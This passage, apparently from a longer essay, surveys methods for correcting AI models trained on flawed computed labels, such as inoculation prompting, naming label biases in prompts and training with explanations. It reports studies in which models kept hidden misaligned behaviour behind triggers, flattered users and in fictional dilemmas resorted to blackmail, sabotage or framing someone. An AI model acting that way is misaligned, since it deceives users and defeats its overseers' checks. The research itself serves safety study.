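A developer can also train on computed labels first and on human data afterwards. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) tested this on choices between gambles. They used BEAST, a psychological theory of such choices, to label about 100,000 artificial problems in one dataset and 85,000 in another. They trained small neural networks to copy the theory, then fine-tuned them on human choices in small steps to avoid erasing what the networks had learned from it.

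On problems from a 2015 prediction competition, the fine-tuned network had a mean squared error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0070 for the best earlier method and 0.0099 for the theory itself. A similar network trained only on the few human choices available had an error of 0.0739.

They also collected 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems, which let them measure how the benefit changed as human data increased:

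| Share of human training data | Error without theory | Error with theory first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 25% | 0.0009 higher than with theory | – |
| 50% | 0.0003 higher than with theory | – |
| 100% | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

With all the data, the theory no longer helped, but its mistakes didn't raise the average error. This is encouraging, although an average could hide mistakes in rare kinds of gamble. The human data were also a random sample of the same kind of problem as the artificial data. A developer correcting a money-only solver would need human labels for cases where trust varies.

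Later training may also hide a learned error without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked for a code format, about ten times the rate on standard questions. Misaligned answers were rare, so the correction mostly worked, but testing only standard questions would have overstated its success.

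### Telling the student what the labels assume

If developers know how their labels are flawed, they can describe the flaw in the training prompt and leave the label as it is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this by training a Llama model on political articles written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They named the viewpoint in each training prompt. In testing, they named the viewpoint as "unbiased", which had never appeared in training.

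| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Biased articles, viewpoint not named | 49.8% |
| Biased articles, viewpoints shuffled | 49.4% |
| Biased articles, viewpoint named correctly | 64.8% |

Naming the viewpoint recovered a little under half of the loss caused by the biased articles. The shuffled version shows that the extra text alone didn't help. But a Claude model graded the answers and a closely related model wrote the training articles, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

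The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer and the model said whether it was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5. The training prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. In testing, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, and the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not show this improvement.

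This problem is easier than that of a solver that always leaves out trust, because the evaluators in training varied, and the less easily swayed ones already rewarded honesty more than flattery. If every prompt describes the label as counting only money, the student has no other kind of label to compare it with. A developer could provide that contrast by using several solvers that count different things and telling the student what each one counts.

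Inoculation prompting means requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), all the restaurant reviews in the training data had high ratings if they mentioned the ambience and low ratings if they didn't. The test data reversed this pattern. The best prompt, which stated the false pattern during training, recovered most of the accuracy lost to it. Prompts that named an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

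Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish written in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

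The method can depend on exact wording. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery with "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but "Respond as if" worked far less well. The unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, uninoculated models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most inoculated models rarely or never did. With the instruction, these models nearly always did, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly invented word as the warning, but negating the warning often still brought out the bad behaviour.

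If the labels come from a solver that ignores trust and the training prompts say "ignore the relationship", a user who later writes "don't ignore the relationship" might trigger the habit they want to avoid. No experiment has tested this with computed labels.

Inoculation also requires knowing the error in advance, and a developer who knows the error can often recompute the labels instead. Inoculation would be most useful when the developer knows that trust matters but can't quantify its value.

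### Explaining the verdict

A training example can include the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests on fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas where the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers used in training also discussed the ethics of the choice.

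A set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set of AI dilemmas 28 times larger. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When Claude didn't rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Explanations don't always have a lasting effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, with reasons why the AIs had rejected the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model behaved no better on tests of autonomous work than one that hadn't been trained on the documents. The Anthropic improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's later training included no safety training.

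Neither team tested sound reasoning from a false premise, which is what a misspecified solver provides. Explanations might spread that premise further than bare answers would. A student trained on "take the first offer" could infer many different rules, but adding "because good relations have no value" gives it one that also applies to staff, neighbours and friends. If good reasons help a student generalise, bad ones might too. Lu and colleagues' agent applied the 28% from its worked answers to another game, but they trained no version on bare answers, so the explanation may not have been the cause.

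The wording of the training answers might affect what a model learns. A developer could test this by training three copies of a model on the same money-only labels. The first would get only the answers, the second would also get the premise that only money matters, stated as a fact, and the third would get that premise as an assumption, as in "counting only money, the first offer is better". If the second copy neglected relationships most in new situations, stating the premise as fact would be the problem. Like belief scratchpads, worked answers would at least let a person notice the false premise.

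### Testing where an assumption fails

The restaurant reviews with the pattern reversed are a good example of how to test a student. The tester names an assumption behind the labels, writes cases where it is false, and checks whether the student's answers change when they should. Each case needs to be paired with another where the assumption is also false but the original label is still right. Otherwise, a student could pass by switching its answer whenever it noticed something unusual.

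The examples below use the printed prisoner's dilemma and the choice between (3, −1.8) and (1, −0.6), where the first number is money and the second is trust. In the repeated version of the dilemma, A responds to any defection by defecting in every later round.

| Assumption in the labels | The answer should change | The answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The players meet once | 50% chance of another round: B cooperates (162 v. 128) | 5% chance: B defects (92 v. 85.3) |
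| 28% of people return cooperation | 15% do: A defects (43.72 v. 41.05) | 25% do: A cooperates (45.75 v. 43.72) |
| Trust has no value | A unit of trust is worth 2 of money: take the second offer (−0.2 v. −0.6) | It is worth 0.5: take the first (2.1 v. 0.7) |

A student that has inherited the assumption will fail the middle column and pass the right-hand one. But it could also fail because it is bad at arithmetic or has learned to give the same answer every time, as Lu and colleagues' self-interested agent apparently did. The tester therefore needs a second student trained on corrected labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* sets out what should be the same in a fair comparison between AI-labelled and clinician-labelled training: the starting model, cases, number of labels, training method, computing power and tests. A hospital that buys a finished model can't make this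 comparison, so it should at least ask where the labels came from.

These tests lose much of their value if developers train on them. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A developer who finds that a student ignores repeated meetings should therefore correct the solver and retrain, then test the new student on a different kind of repeated meeting, such as between a landlord and tenant instead of between two firms.
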